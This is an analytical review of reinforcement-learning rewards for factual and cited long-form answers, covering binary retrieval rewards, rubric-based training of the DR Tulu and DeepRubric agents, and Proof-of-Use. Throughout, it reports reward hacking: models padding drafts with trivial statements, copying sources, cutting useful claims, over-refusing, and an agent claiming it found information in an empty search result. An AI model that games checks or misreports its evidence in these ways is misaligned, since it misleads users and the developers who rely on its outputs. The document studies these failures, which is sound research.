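| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3% | 76.0% | – |
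| Factual precision | 40.6% | 78.0% | 29.6% |
| Factual precision and number of claims | 65.2% | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 66.8% | 78.3% | 79.3% |

A simple claim count produced most of the improvement in recall. KLCF added a few points of precision and nine points of win rate, but on the harder Factory questions its combined score for precision and recall was slightly lower than the claim-count version's (0.242 against 0.247). Recall in these tests is only a count of supported claims, so the results don't show whether KLCF's answers covered the right facts.

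KLCF had larger effects when training began from the base model, without the imitation stage. FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, and the win rate on LongFact was 94.6%. The judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, and responses grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training, so length may have contributed to the win rate.

Removing parts of the reward had effects similar to those in Chen and colleagues' ablation. When trained on only the checklist scores, the model still won 95.0% of LongFact comparisons, but its precision fell slightly below the base model's. When trained on only the truthfulness score, its FActScore reached 69.6%, but it became so cautious that it won only 15.3% of comparisons on Factory.

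KLCF also makes checking faster, because training involves no web searches. Scoring the drafts took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. KLCF's preparation takes about 20 hours on four H100s, but a run of 100 steps then takes 5.9 hours, compared with 31.7 hours with FActScore, so even the first run finishes sooner. KLCF took 2.0 seconds per response, compared with 10.9 seconds for a parallel version of VeriScore, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues built.

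These savings depend on drawing the checklist from the model's own knowledge. The Baidu team designed KLCF to make a model express what it already knows. They acknowledge that it can't teach new facts and may reinforce gaps or errors in the base model's knowledge.

Later work looks for the missing facts outside the model. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) writes a rubric for each question listing the information a full answer should cover, using a reference document where one is available. It adds this coverage score to a reward for factual grounding. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes an evaluation measure that takes its facts from source material, because a question often does not specify everything a good answer should include, and weights them by relevance and importance. Without these weights, a biography of Wildes would be penalized as much for omitting his birthplace as for omitting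 his most famous case.

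## Binary retrieval-augmented reward: no credit for a draft with any error

Meta's reward gives partial credit to a draft with some unsupported claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed partial credit altogether. (This is a different Chen from the first author of the Meta study.) Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is

r = 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the draft, otherwise 0.

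The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to reduce factual errors in finished models without making them worse at other tasks. As in Meta's experiments, the models answered from memory, and only the checker had access to documents.

### One verdict for the whole draft

The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected conversations whose answers contained checkable facts. Before training, the team searched Google with the recorded answer to each question, stored up to ten web pages per question, and dropped questions with fewer than three pages.

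During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored passages that best match the draft. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, then reads the question, the whole draft and the passages in a single pass and returns 1 or 0. This method skips claim extraction and live searches, so it checks two to four times as many drafts as VeriScore in the same time. A typical run of 2,000 steps, each with 16 questions and eight drafts per question, needs 256,000 verdicts.

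This check is faster but uses less evidence. The checker reads about 4,000 tokens of passages for the entire draft, whereas the team's version of VeriScore supplied about 1,000 tokens for every claim. The stored pages also match the recorded answer, so they may not cover a subject that only the new draft mentions.

The binary check passes claims that no document mentions, because the checker is instructed to give a draft full credit unless a document contradicts it. If a biography includes an invented minor prize, VeriScore will probably label the claim unsupported, but the binary check will miss it unless a stored passage conflicts with it.

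An all-or-nothing rule could hardly work without this leniency. At the rates VeriScore's human annotators found (55% of claims supported, 2.8% contradicted), a draft with 20 independent claims would have a 57% chance of containing no contradicted claims, but less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of having all 20 supported.

### The KL penalty in place of a quality term

A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would earn this reward every time. The only safeguard against this in the training objective is the KL penalty, whose strength is β. The starting model already writes helpful answers, so staying close to it should preserve their quality. But the penalty is based on how unlikely the starting model was to write the new draft, whether the change removes a false date or the main point.

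Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the best possible result of such training. The ideal model would write a draft y with probability

p(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. All passing drafts get the same boost over failing ones. As β shrinks towards zero, the failing drafts disappear and the passing ones keep their relative probabilities. If the starting model was twice as likely to write one passing draft as another, the ideal model would be too. The version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presented at ICML in 2026 includes a similar theoretical result, that the reward makes drafts with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones.

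Real models may not be able to represent that ideal. Dymetman illustrates the problem with a toy model that is too simple to reproduce the filtered distribution. The model writes sequences of three symbols, and nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. As the penalty weakened, the model put 97% of its probability on three passing sequences, and then 97% on one. A drafting agent that collapsed in the same way would give a few stock answers that never fail.

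The right β also depends on the starting model. In the ideal case, a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if 10% of drafts pass before training, and 0.45 if half do.

### Why cutting claims pays

If claims are independent, a draft's chance of earning the reward is

P(r = 1) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the chance that the checker finds no contradiction to claim i. With 20 claims that are each 95% safe, the chance is about 36%. With ten, it is about 60%.

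Cutting a claim divides the draft's chance of passing by that claim's pᵢ, so cutting the least safe claims helps most. Suppose 19 claims are each 95% safe and one is 50% safe. The draft passes 19% of the time. Cutting the doubtful claim doubles that to 38%, while cutting one of the others raises it only to 20%. Training therefore most strongly discourages the claims a developer would most want removed.

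But once the doubtful claims are gone, cutting a fairly safe one still raises the draft's chance of passing. Dropping a supported claim never lowers the binary reward, despite the lost information, whereas it always lowers the reward under Meta's precision term, F/(T + 1). Replacing an exact date with "in the early twentieth century" also raises the chance of passing, without making the draft shorter.

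Even Dymetman's ideal model would write shorter drafts on average than the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes ten-claim and 20-claim drafts equally often, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check. Then 63% of the drafts that pass have ten claims. If each claim has only an 80% chance of passing, that share rises to 90%.

GRPO adds to this pressure on difficult questions. If one draft in a group of eight passes, its standardised advantage is +2.65, while each of the other seven gets −0.38. On a subject the model has learned little about, the passing draft is likely to be short or vague.

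The reward also discourages errors more strongly when the documents can expose them. A claim that is false half the time, on a subject where the checker can catch only one error in ten, has a 95% chance of passing the check. That is the same chance as for a well-documented claim that is false one time in 20 and always caught when false.

Another problem is that long reports would rarely pass. If each claim in a 200-claim report has a 98% chance of passing, the whole report has only a 1.8% chance. A group of eight such reports has a 13% chance of including at least one that passes, so most groups would provide no training signal. A developer could score each section separately, but would then need stored documents for each one.

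### Results on Qwen3-8B

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The error rate below is the share of claims that retrieved documents did not support. It is averaged over biographies and descriptions of people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4.1 judge picks the model's answers over reference answers, adjusted for length.

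| Training | Biography errors | Errors on other subjects | Average error rate | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Stand-in judge alone | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The test counted unsupported claims as errors even when nothing contradicted them, so the binary reward's improvement can't come merely from claims that the lenient training check let through.

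Models trained with the two fact-checking rewards had similar error rates, and nearly all of the difference came from biographies. The gap was much larger on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore reward lowered the score by 12.5 points and the binary reward lowered it by less than one. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore-trained model wrote general, superficial descriptions, while the binary-trained model gave details.

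This comparison may be unfair to Meta's design because Chen, Asai and colleagues don't mention a relevance term when they describe their VeriScore reward. In Meta's tests, a judge preferred the untrained model's answers to those of a model trained for precision alone. Chen's team also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, so they used the same benchmarks to help decide when to stop and to show that the model kept its skills. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval even though its training ended after 1,000 steps, half the usual number.

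The binary reward had a clearer lead in accuracy on the smaller Qwen3-4B. It cut the model's error rate from 66.2% to 37.7%, while the VeriScore reward cut it to 46.9%.

Training on the stand-in judge alone made the model less accurate. This judge rated each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10 without retrieved evidence. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised its score by only 0.1. Judge training barely improved AlpacaEval scores, and it lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 87.2 to 82.2. Qwen3-4B's IFEval score fell from 86.1 to 74.3, and its long-form error rate rose by about two points.

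A more specific judge can have the same weakness. In *From Refuse to Richness*, a reward based only on how many rubric points an answer covers raised Qwen3-4B's factual claims per answer from 16.0 to 36.0, but cut the share of answers with no unsupported sentences from 21.4% to 9.7%.

### Shorter biographies and more refusals

On biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 to five. Chen, Asai and colleagues interpret this as selective filtering, in which the model drops what it is unsure of and keeps the rest. The counts fit that explanation, but they don't show that the model kept the same facts, because swapping a few specific facts for easier ones would produce the same totals.

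On short questions, where the model could answer "I don't know", training also reduced wrong answers far more than correct ones. The model rarely gave that response before training, but afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame. Wrong answers on PopQA fell by 44.4 percentage points and correct answers by about two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell by 21.7 points and correct ones by about five. When the team told the model to guess anyway, it scored as well as before on both sets, so training had not reduced its ability to answer.

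This kind of abstention is useful, but declining everything would receive just as much reward. Refusing outright is especially harmful in long documents. *Only Say What You Know* reports that an abstention-based method lowered Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore F1 from 65.6 to 30.2.

A stricter all-or-nothing reward made models omit useful material. In *From Refuse to Richness*, one reward gives 1 only if every factual sentence has support, so a single claim that the sources don't mention fails the whole draft. With the DeepSeek model used in these experiments, answers became drastically shorter within a few training steps, and the team had to add a penalty for very short answers.

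In FACTS Grounding, the model answers from a supplied document, which is closer to a drafting agent's work. The Qwen3-4B results on this benchmark average the verdicts of two judge models.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| All-or-nothing support | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Support, rubric coverage and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |

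The last row comes from a weighted sum of full support (0.5), coverage (0.4) and relevance (0.1), so an answer with an error can still earn up to half the reward. This produced much fuller answers, but far fewer were fully supported. For a legal brief, a developer might well prefer the second row and add the missing points by hand.

### Variants that the model exploited

Chen, Asai and colleagues also changed parts of their design one at a time. Each change let the model raise its reward in a way that made its answers worse.

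| Variant | What the model exploited |
| --- | --- |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | Very short, uninformative answers passed |
| VeriScore converted to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5 | The score still depended on writing style |
| Share of claims that nothing contradicts | Correct but less relevant statements raised the share |
| Factuality rating from 0 to 10 | The checker favoured certain styles |

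Raising β to 0.003 prevented the very short answers. Oddly, the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003. The team doesn't name the model in this test, so it may have been Qwen3-4B.

Under the binary rule, no number of true statements can make up for an error, but the second and third variants encourage padding. A draft with eight supported claims out of 20 scores 0.4 and misses the threshold. If the model adds four trivially true statements, the draft has 12 out of 24 and passes with all its errors intact. Similarly, a draft with one contradicted claim in ten scores 0.90, and ten safe additions raise the score to 0.95.

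Under the binary rule, a drafting agent gains nothing by adding trivial statements, but it can still gain by replacing specific statements with trivial ones. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies a reward based on the share of supported sentences, and it separates vacuous sentences from copied ones and from those the model wrote itself, which the binary check does not do.

The same model gave both the 0–10 rating and the binary verdict, and it judged the whole draft in both cases. The rating's failure suggests that whole-draft checking isn't enough without the binary score. On a finer scale, the drafting model can gain a point by sounding more reliable, even if no fact has changed.

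### A comparison by another team

In *Only Say What You Know*, researchers from Peking University and Microsoft rebuilt the binary and VeriScore rewards and compared them with a method of their own. Their method teaches a model to label the reliability of its reasoning before it writes the answer. They create the training examples in three steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step.
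2. A step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims has support. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps, without adding anything new.

The model then learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. In a sample of 1,000, rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Smaller models also go through a second stage, distillation, where they write their own answers and learn to match a larger model's word-by-word predictions.

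These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of questions except in the last column. Recall is again the R of F1@K.

| Training | VeriScore F1 | Precision | Recall | Biography precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6 | 60.2% | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 60.3% | 78.0% | 29.7% |
| Binary reward | 65.8 | 62.7% | 76.2% | 29.6% |
| Reliability labels | 69.1 | 70.8% | 73.1% | 45.6% |
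| Reliability labels and distillation | 70.6 | 69.7% | 76.8% | 44.0% |

The binary reward slightly raised average precision and lowered recall, as expected from its incentives. But it did not improve biographies, whereas in the original experiments biography precision more than doubled, from 23.8% to 54.2%. The two teams used different training questions and checkers. *Only Say What You Know* also gives no value for β in its rebuilt version, so a poorly tuned penalty could explain the failure. If so, the reward is hard to reproduce from its formula alone.

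On Llama-3.1-8B, the binary reward raised F1 to 68.1, almost exactly as much as the VeriScore reward did. All the gain came from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 81.0%, while precision stayed close to 63%. The binary rule gives no credit for additional facts, so something else probably caused the increase, possibly the preliminary training that taught the Llama models to write out their reasoning.

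The reliability labels did better than either reward, but the test favoured them. VeriScore labelled their training data and also graded the final answers, and GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the final grading. The labels also made Qwen3-8B's answers 63% shorter. The F1 score understates how much information a reader might lose as a result, because it doesn't count supported claims beyond K.

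Access to documents improved biographies much more than any of this training did. Retrieved evidence raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's biography F1 from 39.9 to 84.4. Reliability labels and distillation then raised it to 88.2. On another set of information-seeking questions, retrieval alone added only two points, and training added another eight.

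## DR Tulu: rubrics and citation scores for research reports

DR Tulu searches while it works, whereas the models in the last two sections answered from memory and only the checker could look anything up. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained this 8-billion-parameter agent to write long research reports with citations. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and other institutions, released it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026.

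The agent can search the web, open pages and search scientific papers for relevant paragraphs. Each result is a snippet with an ID. To cite a snippet, the agent wraps its own claim in a tag containing that ID, so a program can pair every cited claim with the text it relies on.

Training starts from Qwen3-8B and has two stages. The model first imitates about 16,000 worked examples, mostly written by GPT-5. Shao and colleagues filtered the long examples for correct formatting but did not test whether the citations supported the text. The second stage is GRPO on about 9,000 questions, with eight drafts per question. Some of the questions come from Search Arena, but the reward does not use its votes.

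### A rubric in place of a reviewer

The quality term in this reward is a rubric. A stand-in judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores how well a report meets each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the scores combine as

S = Σ wₖ · judge(k) / (sum of the positive weights),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth 1 each and a third, worth −1, for copying text from sources. A report that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and copies nothing scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. If it does copy, it scores 0.5/2, or 0.25.

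The judge sees the question, the report and one criterion, but no source documents, so it can reliably check a fact only if the criterion states it. A report could satisfy "discuss benchmarks" with an invented benchmark, but "mention benchmarks A and B" is harder to fake. When a language model wrote criteria from memory, only 22% were specific in this way.

Shao and colleagues raised that share to 56% by running a search on each question before training and giving the results to a language model, which wrote criteria based on them. These initial criteria stay in use throughout training. For about 4,000 questions from an existing dataset, they used the rubrics that came with it.

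### How the rubrics change during training

At each training step, GPT-4.1 compares the eight drafts for a question and their search results, then proposes new rubric criteria. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the rubric does not yet mention, and negative criteria penalise faults.

In a small demonstration, the team trained a model repeatedly on one request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (writing using retrieved documents). The initial rubric required only a mention of the first paper on the subject. Some drafts were Python code, which the rubric did not forbid. After the rubric generator added a criterion against irrelevant code, such drafts became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric.

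To keep the list short, the software measures how much the eight drafts' scores vary on each added criterion. It deletes any criterion with no variation and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most. A criterion that every draft meets has no effect under GRPO but still requires eight calls to the judge.

This rule makes the rubric good at catching faults that only some drafts have. The generator's instructions exclude faults that all eight drafts share, and the software would delete a criterion for one anyway. A negative criterion also disappears once no draft has the fault, so the generator has to detect the fault again if it returns.

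### The citation reward

Three smaller rewards accompany the rubric, for correct formatting, for searching (up to three searches count) and for citations. The citation reward starts by splitting the report into claims. It then gives each claim c a recall score r and a precision score p:

| Claim | Recall r | Precision p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited | 1 if the snippets fully support it, 0.5 if partially, 0 if not | 1 if the snippets are relevant, 0 if not |
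| Uncited, needs a source | 0 | 1 |
| Uncited, needs no source | 1 | 1 |

A language model makes these judgements, including whether an uncited claim needs a source. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

f(c) = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0.

The reward also includes a validity score V, the share of distinct cited IDs that match a snippet the agent actually retrieved. V is 0 if the report cites nothing. The total is

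citation reward = 0.6 × (average of f over all claims) + 0.4 × V.

V catches the invented references that Naboulsi studied, because a made-up ID matches nothing.

For example, a report might make three claims. The first is fully supported, so f = 1. The second is partly supported by a relevant snippet, so r = 0.5, p = 1 and f = 0.67. The third is uncited and needs a source, so f = 0. The average f is 0.56. Both cited IDs are real, so V = 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.73.

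The agent has several ways to raise this score:

| Change to the report | Average f | Citation reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Cite an irrelevant snippet for the third claim | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Add three linking sentences that need no source | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Delete the third claim | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Find full support for the third claim | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Delete the second and third claims | 1.00 | 1.00 |

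Deleting the uncited claim raises the reward by 0.17 whether or not the claim is true, because the formula doesn't measure truth. Finding a source for it would raise the reward by 0.20. In general, if the other claims' average score is a, deleting an uncited claim gives a times the gain from fully supporting it. When a is 0.9, the agent gets 90% of the gain without another search.

The binary reward in the previous section also encouraged the agent to cut claims, especially those likely to fail the check. The citation score encourages it to cut claims that lack a source, however certain they are. A careful editor might make some of the same cuts, because readers can't easily check an unsourced claim. But the agent can cut a report's main point for lacking a source as readily as it cuts a minor detail.

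The rubric discourages deleting a claim that is needed to meet a criterion, but not deleting a true and useful fact that no criterion mentions. As the table's second row shows, a misleading citation also scores no worse than a missing one, so the agent loses nothing by attaching a doubtful snippet that the judge might accept. The judge reads all of a claim's snippets joined together, so citing everything retrieved doesn't necessarily lower the score.

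### Copying the source

The safest way to earn f = 1 is to copy the snippet, because a copied sentence is fully supported by definition, while a paraphrase might receive only partial credit. The search engines in Liu and colleagues' audit showed the same pattern.

Shao and colleagues say negative criteria can identify and suppress reward gaming, such as copying text verbatim to raise citation precision. Ai2's November 2025 announcement, *DR Tulu*, adds two more targets: padding a report with irrelevant material to seem thorough, and piling up citations without combining what the sources say. However, the measured example of a negative criterion involves the Python code, not copying, so it is unclear how much copying the rubrics prevented.

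The model may have learned some of this copying before reinforcement learning. One published training example, an overview of AI in education written by GPT-5, has a cited passage that repeats its snippet almost word for word, leaving out an abbreviation and a closing date range. A model that learns from many such examples will already copy often when reinforcement learning begins. If all eight drafts copy to the same degree, the deletion rule removes the criterion meant to stop copying.

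### Results by training stage

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks that score long answers against rubrics. ScholarQA and ResearchQA cover research literature, HealthBench covers health, and DeepResearch Bench covers general subjects.

| Stage | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
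| After supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

(The four scores in the middle row average 54.5, slightly more than the published 53.9.)

Training DR Tulu to imitate GPT-5 accounts for about two-thirds of its total improvement. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on every benchmark by 6.4 to 16.0 points. OpenAI's 2025 Deep Research system averaged 64.9 on the same benchmarks and cost about $1.80 per ScholarQA question, compared with $0.002 for DR Tulu.

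The ScholarQA score is the average of four measures: rubric coverage, answer precision, citation precision and citation recall. During reinforcement learning these rose by 11.0, 7.8, 25.2 and 20.0 points, so about 70% of the ScholarQA gain came from citations. Citations also explain most of DR Tulu's lead over other open models. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent from 2025, did nearly as well on rubric coverage and answer precision but wrote no citations, so it scored 0 on both citation measures and 46.5 overall.

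The fourth measure of a good report, whether it reaches the right answer, is less common in these benchmarks. Shao and colleagues came closest with 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, for which medical experts had recorded the key facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search stated those facts more often than DR Tulu, although DR Tulu was competitive on how well its citations supported its claims. One of the paper's claim-checking prompts is lenient because it counts a relevant-looking title as support when only the source's title is available.

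Training reward was a poor guide to quality when the team compared models with different starting points. A model that skipped the supervised stage reached a higher training reward than one that completed it, but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model may have learned to exploit preferences of GPT-4.1-mini that the benchmarks' judges didn't share.

### What the type of rubric changed

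In a shorter experiment, the team trained three models for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics. One used the same general criteria for every question, such as thoroughness and coherence. The other two used criteria written for each question, one from a model's memory and the other from search results.

| Rubric | ScholarQA | Average of the other three | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
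| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Written from memory | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Written from search results | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

The search-based rubric had the best overall average, mainly because it avoided losses on the other benchmarks. All three versions gained at least 7 points on ScholarQA, but none improved the average of the other benchmarks. The citation reward is a likely reason, since the comparison runs used it for the first 650 steps and only ScholarQA's score here includes citation measures.

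Longer training did improve the other benchmarks. In a separate comparison, letting the rubrics evolve added up to 2 points over fixed search-based rubrics, and the gap widened during training. The judge didn't have to be a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and scored reports against them, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models.

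### Was the citation reward needed?

Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because they found it had levelled off and was slowing training dramatically. DR Tulu's ScholarQA reports contain about 36 citations each. If the training drafts had a similar number, checking support and relevance for every citation in a step's 256 drafts would take roughly 18,000 calls to the judge.

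To test the decision, they trained two copies of the step-650 model to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 across the four benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the copy without it. On ScholarQA, they scored 86.4 and 86.7, respectively. The researchers conclude that the gains came from the rubric rather than the citation reward.

The test supports only the narrower conclusion that another 650 steps of the citation reward added nothing measurable. Both copies had already trained with that reward for 650 steps and had presumably gained most of the benefit. Removing it afterwards can't show how a model trained without it from the start would have performed. The published comparison also gives only the overall ScholarQA score, so better content could hide a loss in citation quality.

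There is some evidence of such a loss. The team switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped, so the final model was trained with it for about 1,300 steps in total. The model's documentation, rl-research's *DR-Tulu-8B*, lists releases from steps 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed ScholarQA scores for the first two, so readers can compare citation performance between them.

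| Checkpoint | Rubric coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised training | 81.4 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Step 1,000 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Step 1,900 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Step 4,000 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

All of the improvement in citations came in the first 1,000 steps, and the citation reward was on for most of them. After that, rubric coverage kept rising while citation recall fell by 4.5 points. The test had only 100 questions, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but the pattern suggests that the citation reward taught the model to cite early in training and that the rubric did not fully maintain the skill. A run without the citation reward would show how much of the early gain it caused.

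### DeepRubric: writing the question after the rubric

Zhu and colleagues released DeepRubric in June 2026. Their starting point is that a question rarely reveals everything a good answer should contain, so a rubric written from the question will have gaps. They reverse the order:

1. A language model picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into narrower and narrower sub-questions, retrieving documents for each. The resulting tree has about 55 sub-questions.
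2. The model selects about five of the narrowest ones and combines them into a single research question.
3. It writes about seven criteria from the same material. Just over half concern specific facts, and the rest concern reasoning, such as making a comparison.
4. GPT-5.1 checks that the question and criteria match, and revises or rejects them if they don't.

GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the examples, but when Zhu and colleagues used the unrevised criteria, the average on three benchmarks fell only from 67.1 to 65.6. That was still higher than the average with criteria written from memory (64.8) or from search results (63.3). In this experiment, searching before writing the rubric gave worse results than using memory alone, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found.

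The criteria stay fixed during training, and the reward is

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching.

With these weights, deleting the uncited claim from the three-claim report would add about 0.03 to R. If that claim alone satisfied one of seven equally weighted rubric criteria, deleting it would also subtract about 0.07, so the agent should keep it. If no criterion mentions the claim, deleting it raises R with no offsetting loss.

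The citation reward keeps DR Tulu's claim scores and its 0.6 and 0.4 weights but replaces the validity score with

v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).

Here v is the old validity score, m is the share of cited passages that are more than a few words long, d measures how evenly citations are spread through the report, and n increases with the number of valid sources, up to six. The new terms discourage reports with one perfect citation, but they do little to discourage deleting uncited claims, because deletion leaves v, m and n unchanged.

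Copying may be a bigger risk in this version. The judge's instructions describe a fully supported statement as one where "statement and snippet parts are almost identical", so a faithful paraphrase could score lower than a copy. DeepRubric also lacks DR Tulu's safeguard, because its checking step treats negative criteria as errors and usually removes them. None of its three benchmarks measures copying.

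### DeepRubric's results

DeepRubric-8B also starts from Qwen3-8B. Its supervised stage used only 200 examples. The model searched a local document collection during training and the live web during testing.

| Model | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | ScholarQA | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu, step 1,900 | 9,700 | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 68.2 |
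| DR Tulu, step 4,000 | 27,000 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 69.8 |
| DeepRubric, 9,000 questions | 750 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 68.3 |
| DeepRubric, 18,000 questions | – | 86.3 | 78.0 | 43.9 | 69.4 |

Zhu and colleagues compare their model with DR Tulu's step-1,900 release and find that it performs as well with about a thirteenth of the GPU time. DR Tulu's final version scores slightly higher on average than both DeepRubric models. The ResearchQA scores are not strictly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues used 200 of the questions and Shao and colleagues used 776.

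Part of the saving comes from local search and different hardware, so the number of drafts each run needed is a fairer measure. DeepRubric needed 71,680 drafts, and DR Tulu needed 486,400 by step 1,900. DeepRubric's citation precision of 91.5 and recall of 72.2 are close to those of DR Tulu's final version.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their criteria could detect false statements. They took 750 of their model's reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name, a date or whether a study had been replicated. With ties counted as half, the original scored higher than the altered version in 94% of pairs under the tree-based criteria and 87% under criteria written from search results. This is direct evidence that a rubric can catch some factual errors, although a single wrong date would be harder to detect.

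One published example shows how caution about sources can hurt a report. Asked to summarise consulting firms' investments in AI, DR Tulu wrote that it could not retrieve several important items, and so made only cautious general statements about them. Its report scored 32.6 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 47.6 for DeepRubric's. A reward for leaving out unsourced claims would encourage this caution, but one example chosen by a competing team can't establish the cause.

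Unlike most work on these rewards, the DeepRubric study includes a human evaluation. Three evaluators with research experience read 30 pairs of reports without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric's reports to DR Tulu's on factual support in 15 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 8 ties. DeepRubric led more narrowly on citation quality, 11 to 7, and on overall preference, 12 to 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time.

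## Proof-of-Use and CaRR: citations to evidence the agent did not use

DR Tulu's citation reward doesn't distinguish between claims the agent based on the cited snippet and claims it wrote from memory before looking for a source to cite. Adding a source afterwards does little harm when the agent's memory is right, but when its memory is wrong or a search finds nothing useful, an agent that works this way continues as though it had evidence.

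Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. An agent does it by earning a high reward for well-formed searches and right answers while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the searches returned. They blame the usual reward for search agents,

R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × correctness,

which ignores everything between the search and the answer. An agent that misuses a calculator usually gets a wrong number or an error message, but an agent that ignores a search result may leave no trace.

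Ma and colleagues looked for two signs of the problem, one of which is an agent relying on a single tool. They retrained DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent, with the usual reward and a larger set of tools. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. This is weak evidence, since the search snippets may have been enough for many questions.

The other, more direct sign comes from a test in Proof-of-Use that replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next query. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The paper reports that this contrast held across queries, but it gives only one example and no count.

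### The Proof-of-Use reward

The agent can search the web, open pages, search a local document collection and query a knowledge graph, which is a database of links between people, places and things. Every result has an ID. After each search, the agent must begin its next reasoning step by stating whether the results were helpful and, if so, listing the IDs of those it will use.

The citation reward gives a step +1 if the declaration is well formed and consistent and lists only real IDs, and −1 otherwise. The draft's score is the average over all steps after the first, or 0 if the agent never searched. This tests only form, so an agent could get +1 at every step by writing "helpful" and copying any ID from the results, or by writing "not helpful" every time.

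The altered-evidence test makes such habits less profitable. The software picks one step, changes the evidence and measures how the probability of the verdict "helpful" changes. If the agent had called the results helpful, the software replaces the cited text with something off-topic, and the reward is the fall in that probability. If the agent had called them unhelpful, it replaces one result with a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is the rise. These invented numbers show the effect:

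| Agent | Change to the evidence | P("helpful") before | P("helpful") after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the results | Off-topic text | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
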